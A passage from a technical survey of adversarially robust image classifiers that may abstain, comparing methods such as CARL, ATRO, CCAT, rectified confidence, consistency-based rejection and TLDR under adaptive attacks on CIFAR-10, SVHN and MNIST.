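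| Outlier removal, linear classifiers without noise | Choose any test distribution | The same data, with normally distributed clean inputs and no oracle | Both shares at most ε, in time m^O(log 1/ε) |
| Nearest neighbour with a threshold | Move the features any distance along a random line | m labelled training examples, well separated by class | Wrong label with probability of about m·(cτ/r)^(k−1) |
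| Sequential, clean distribution known | Inject any inputs, adaptively | The label after each round | V·ln T mistakes, at most 2 expected clean abstentions |
| Sequential, clean distribution unknown | Inject any inputs, fixed in advance | The label after each round | √(VT) mistakes and clean abstentions in total |
| Sequential, unknown, linear classifiers in the plane | Inject any inputs, adaptively | The label after each round | T^(2/3) mistakes and clean abstentions in total |

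Dividing √(VT) by the number of rounds, T, gives √(V/T) per round, which is Rejectron's rate with T in place of n. A sequential learner that sees the label after each round therefore needs neither a clean training set nor advance access to the test inputs, at least against an attacker who does not adapt.

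## Training methods and how they fare under attack

Guarantees such as Rejectron's give no useful numbers for neural networks, and certificates cover only small perturbation budgets. Researchers have therefore mostly trained image classifiers to abstain using methods without guarantees, then tested their robustness by attacking them. The main methods date from 2019 to 2024, and their accuracy figures are no longer current. The budget limits the change to each pixel, except where it is Euclidean.

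### Attacking a classifier that may abstain

An attack on an abstaining classifier must produce a wrong label that the classifier accepts, whereas an ordinary attack needs only a wrong label. In the running example, lowering yα is enough to do both, because it moves the score into the abstention band and then out the other side. With a neural network and many labels, the quickest way to a wrong label may lead to a point where the network abstains.

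Suppose a network with ten classes abstains when its confidence, the highest class probability, is below 0.6. At one point, the true class has probability 0.05 and the other nine have about 0.11 each, so the network abstains. At another, the true class has probability 0.10 and one wrong class has 0.85, so the network gives the wrong label. The usual attack minimizes the probability of the true class, so it selects the first point over the second.

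An adaptive attack aims for the second kind of point. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, search for the altered image on which some wrong class has the highest possible probability. For networks with an extra output for abstaining, Laidlaw and Feizi maximise

(highest score of any wrong class) − max{z_y, z_a},

where z_y and z_a are the scores of the true class and of abstention. When this is positive, a wrong class beats both.

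Inputs that a network accepts but mislabels can be hard to find. Laidlaw and Feizi noticed that they sometimes lay in a narrow gap between the regions where the network was right and where it abstained, and that their attack stepped over it. They made the steps shrink as the attack went on, and ran six attacks on each network. On one CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255, each attack alone got an accepted wrong label on between 4.1% and 9.0% of the test images, and at least one of the six succeeded on 12.1%.

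A classifier that abstains can appear more robust than it is if it is tested with an attack, even a strong one, that doesn't account for abstention. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for testing classifiers that always answer. Palumbo and colleagues ran it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that abstains near its decision boundary, and measured a robust accuracy with detection of 59.2%. This fell to 45.8% when they used an attack that also pushes the altered image away from the boundary.

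### Why early detectors looked strong

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and found altered images much harder to detect than earlier work had suggested. Many of the detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know which one was in use. The properties thought to distinguish altered images were not intrinsic to them.

Most early evaluations used only fixed attacks. A typical detector applies a statistical test to a network's internal features, and an attacker who knows that test can search for an image that passes it.

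An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. Raghuram and colleagues, whose 2021 detector is among those Tramèr reviewed, used adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 4. Their classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, and the detector missed up to 19% of attacks and raised false alarms on up to 20% of clean images. These errors total at most 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that budget, so the attacks were probably much weaker than the strongest possible.

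The measured error also depends on how many times a network is attacked. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with many random starting points, 84 runs in all, on images of house numbers (the SVHN data set) with a budget of 0.03. They measured error as the number of images on which an attack gets a wrong label accepted, divided by the number on which it gets any label accepted. For a network trained by their own method, the most successful single run gave an error of 23.6%, and taking the worst result for each image across all runs gave 39.1%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. A test with few runs would therefore have understated the error much more for their method than for ordinary adversarial training.

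Some papers report only the area under a curve that covers every possible threshold. Tramèr could not turn this area into a bound on robust error. It includes performance at thresholds nobody would use because they reject too many clean images. Stutz and colleagues instead set the threshold using only clean data, so that the network rejects at most 1% of the clean images it labels correctly.

### Learning when to abstain

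CARL (combined abstention robustness learning), the method of Laidlaw and Feizi, trains a network with an extra abstain output. Let p_y be the probability the network gives to the true class and p_a the probability it gives to abstaining. Training minimises

−ln p_y(x) + λ·ℓ(x′),

plus a term that limits how sharply the scores change near the input. Here x′ is an altered image from an adaptive attack, and ℓ is either −ln(p_y + p_a) or the product of −ln p_y and −ln p_a. Both versions of ℓ are small when the network is confident in the true class or in abstaining. The first term of the loss penalises abstention on clean images, so the network has to learn where abstaining is worth it.

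Laidlaw and Feizi compared CARL with their simpler margin rule, which abstains on inputs within a fixed distance of the decision boundary of an adversarially trained network. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8/255. The adversarial error is the share of images that an attack causes the classifier to mislabel without abstaining.

| Method | Clean: right | Clean: abstains | Clean: wrong | Adversarial error |
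|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Margin rule, distance 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| CARL, product loss, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Margin rule, distance 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, product loss, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

CARL does slightly better than the margin rule, even though it was tested against six attacks and the margin rule against only one. Its clearest advantage is on clean images, where it rarely gives a wrong answer. With either method, however, the network has to abstain on about a third of clean images to bring the adversarial error below 30%.

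*ATRO*, by Kato and colleagues, uses a separate function r and answers only when r(x) is positive. It trains r and the score f together on the largest value, over all x′ in the ball, of

max{1 + (a/2)·(r(x′) − y·f(x′)), d·(1 − b·r(x′)), 0},

where a and b are positive constants. The first term grows when the classifier is willing to answer but its score does not clearly favour the right label. The second grows when it is inclined to abstain, in proportion to the cost d. For linear functions one can compute the worst case directly, and Kato and colleagues bound the difference between training and test loss in that case. They have no such bound for neural networks, and they extend the method to more than two labels only by heuristics.

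### Rectified confidence

A third way of learning when to abstain starts from true confidence, which Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, define as the probability that a network gives to the true label. True confidence can't be observed at test time, but it would be a much better signal than ordinary confidence. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and set the threshold to reject at most 5% of the images it labelled correctly. The network was right on 57.2% of the images it accepted using ordinary confidence, and on 88.8% of those it accepted using true confidence.

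Since the true label is unknown, the network is trained to estimate its true confidence. It multiplies its ordinary confidence c by an extra output A, between 0 and 1, to get the rectified confidence R = A·c. The ideal value of A is 1 when the predicted label is right, and the true confidence divided by c when it is wrong.

R provably separates right answers from wrong ones if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, for some 0 ≤ ξ < 1, and c is above 1/(2 − ξ).

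- If the label is right, A is at least 1 − ξ/2. So R is at least c(1 − ξ/2), which is more than 1/2.
- If the label is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 1 − c. So R is at most (1 − c) + cξ/2 = 1 − c(1 − ξ/2), which is less than 1/2.

With ξ = 0.1, this covers every input where the confidence is above about 0.53 and A is off by at most 0.05. Among these inputs, accepting only those with R above 1/2 rejects all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, whether or not an attack caused the mistakes.

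However, the theorem assumes that A is close to its ideal value, and an A that meets this assumption already detects confident mistakes. When the network gives a wrong label with a confidence of 0.9, for example, the ideal A is at most 0.11. An attacker can look for inputs on which A is much higher, and the operator cannot check A's accuracy without the true label, so the theorem is not a certificate.

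In practice, A learned only a little of what it was supposed to. Under the same kind of attack, using the rectified confidence gave an accuracy of 58.4%. That is about one percentage point better than ordinary confidence, out of the 31 or so that the true confidence would have gained. (These experiments used R alone and left out the separate condition on c.)

Pang and colleagues also found that an attacker had to change an image about 2.6 times as much to get a wrong label with high rectified confidence as to get a wrong label alone. But they counted an attack as successful only if it raised R above the median for the training images. A threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers would be much easier to pass.

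### Teaching low confidence around the data

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the right label throughout the ball. CCAT, the method of Stutz and colleagues, teaches it to lose confidence as the image moves away from the original. For an altered image at distance r, the training target gives the true label a weight of

(1 − r/γ)^10

and spreads the remaining weight evenly over all the classes. With ten classes, the target confidence is 1 for the original image, 0.64 at a twentieth of the budget, 0.41 at a tenth and barely above 0.1 at half the budget. At test time the network abstains when its confidence is low.

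CCAT is trained to lower its confidence steeply close to the original image, which probably explains why tiny changes were enough to make it abstain on nearly every digit when Chen and colleagues tested it.

Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network's confidence would stay low outside the ball too, so that it would withstand attacks it was not trained on. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, by their own measure of error and with the threshold set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. At the training budget of 0.03, CCAT's error was 68.4%, somewhat worse than the 62.7% for ordinary adversarial training. Against Euclidean attacks with a budget of 2, which neither network was trained on, CCAT's error was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for ordinary adversarial training. On the clean images each network accepted, CCAT's error was 6.7% and the other network's was 15.5%.

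Stutz and colleagues also give a small theoretical example in which two points with different labels are exactly γ apart. Adversarial training mislabels the rarer of the two, while CCAT can get both right. The example shows only that CCAT can be accurate, although they present it as reconciling accuracy with robustness. An attacker can move either point onto the other, where the classifier gives the other point's label as it would for a clean input. Any classifier that labels both points correctly therefore has a robust error with detection of 1.

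### The methods under common attacks

These methods were tested with different networks, attacks and error measures, so the published figures do not show which is best. Pang and colleagues tested several of them on CIFAR-10 with the same network design and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy on accepted images when the threshold rejects at most 5% of correctly classified images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The multi-target attack tries each wrong label in turn.

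| Method | Clean images | Projected gradient descent | Multi-target attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ATRO* | 73.4% | 36.0% | 32.5% |
| CARL | 85.5% | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| CCAT | 92.4% | 51.7% | 34.2% |
| TRADES, ordinary confidence | 86.1% | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| TRADES, rectified confidence | 86.5% | 58.5% | 54.8% |

Abstaining at low confidence, without special training for abstention, worked better under attack than CARL, ATRO or CCAT. The attacks in the table target only the label and ignore the abstention rule, so the results probably overstate how robust all the methods are. ATRO's accuracy is low even on clean images, so its poor results may be partly due to going from two labels to ten.

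Pang and colleagues also report 84.3% accuracy for rectified confidence under AutoAttack, far above their other results. This is an artefact of AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails to change a label. All the correctly labelled images in the test were therefore unaltered, and the network could separate them from the altered ones fairly easily.

Chen and colleagues ran a stricter comparison, with attacks that target each method's abstention rule. They included their own defence, consistent prediction-based rejection, which can be added to any trained network. It uses ten steps of projected gradient descent to search for a nearby image that the network labels differently, and abstains if it finds one. Palumbo and colleagues later used the same check. On CIFAR-10, the search covers a radius of 0.0055, less than a fifth of the attack budget. At this radius, the defence abstains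 on about 5% of the clean images that the network labels correctly.

This defence is awkward to attack because the search result has no simple derivative for the attacker to follow. Chen and colleagues run the search exactly, but compute the gradient as if it had returned the image unchanged. Their main attack looks for an image where the same wrong class has a high probability both at the image and at the point the search reaches, so that the two labels agree and are both wrong.

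The table gives the robust error with detection, so abstaining on an altered image does not count as an error. For every method, the threshold rejects about 5% of correctly labelled clean images.

| Method | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ordinary confidence | 0.539 | 0.500 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, ordinary confidence | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
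| CCAT | 0.547 | 0.723 | 0.912 |
| Adversarial training, rectified confidence | 0.552 | 0.512 | 0.887 |
| Adversarial training, consistency check | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES, consistency check | 0.380 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

Rectified confidence loses its small benefit once the attack targets it, and CCAT loses more. Stutz and colleagues found that CCAT clearly beat ordinary adversarial training on SVHN at budgets of 0.03 and 0.06. Chen and colleagues tested nearly the same budgets and found CCAT slightly worse at the lower one and clearly worse at the higher. The two tests use different thresholds and measures of error, so only their rankings are comparable. Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poor results to their stronger attacks.

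The consistency check has the lowest error in every column, though at 16/255 it still fails on more than three quarters of the images. It does much better on MNIST, where its error is 0.096 at a budget of 0.4 with networks adversarially trained for a budget of 0.3. With the same training, ordinary confidence has an error of 1.

Its weakness on MNIST is that attackers can often force it to abstain. With TRADES and a perturbation budget of 0.3, the robust error with detection was only 0.042, but an attacker could cause either an abstention or a wrong label for 99.6% of the digits. If each abstention counted as a loss of 0.2, the average loss under attack would be between 0.20 and 0.23, so a classifier that always abstained would do at least about as well. The average loss is much lower under Chen and colleagues' own loss functions, because they penalize abstention less when the image has been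 changed more, and most of these abstentions require fairly large changes.

### Retraining on the test batch

Palumbo and colleagues combined the consistency check with retraining, in a method they call TLDR. Like Rejectron, it receives the whole batch of test images, some of them altered, before it has to answer. It trains a network in two ways at once:

1. On the labelled training images, it uses ordinary adversarial training.
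2. On the unlabelled test images, it trains the network to keep its own current label throughout the ball around each image.

The finished network then applies the consistency check, a heuristic form of Tramèr's construction, within a quarter of the attack budget. Training takes at most about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, but the defender has to repeat it for every batch. This is practical when the batch is about as large as the training set.

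The attacker has to alter the images before the final network exists, so the strongest attack simulates the defender's training. In each of ten rounds, it trains a network on the current altered batch, then changes the images to fool all the networks trained so far. It leaves an image alone if the earlier networks tended to mislabel the clean version or abstain on it, because abstaining on a clean image counts as an error. On a small network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this attack reduced robust accuracy to 73.9%, compared with 75.6% for AutoAttack aimed at a stand-in network and 85.3% for an attack that simulated the retraining but ignored the abstention rule.

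With a larger network, TLDR reached a robust accuracy of 81.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which Palumbo and colleagues compare with 71.1% for the best earlier method. The two figures measure different things, because the earlier classifier always had to answer, whereas TLDR could abstain on altered images without penalty. TLDR abstained on 11.1% of the images in the attacked test, so even if all of these abstentions were on altered images, it correctly labelled at least 81.6 − 11.1 = 70.5% of the images.

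TLDR may therefore give no more right answers than the earlier classifier, which used a much larger network. It is more certain that TLDR gives fewer wrong answers, which make up at most 18.4% of its responses, compared with 28.9% for the earlier classifier. The results on CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern. TLDR had a robust accuracy of 57.9% and abstained on 17.1% of the images, so it was right on at least 40.8%, compared with 42.7% for the best earlier classifier. An attacker who wanted abstentions could presumably cause more of them, since the attack in these tests was designed to cause errors.

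Palumbo and colleagues also tested Rejectron with an attack designed for it. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, Rejectron had a robust accuracy of 72.1% and abstained on 27.4% of the images, while TLDR had 97.2% and abstained on 12.6%. On CIFAR-10, Rejectron's highest robust accuracy was 14.5%, at a setting where it never abstained. Other settings brought it close to zero.
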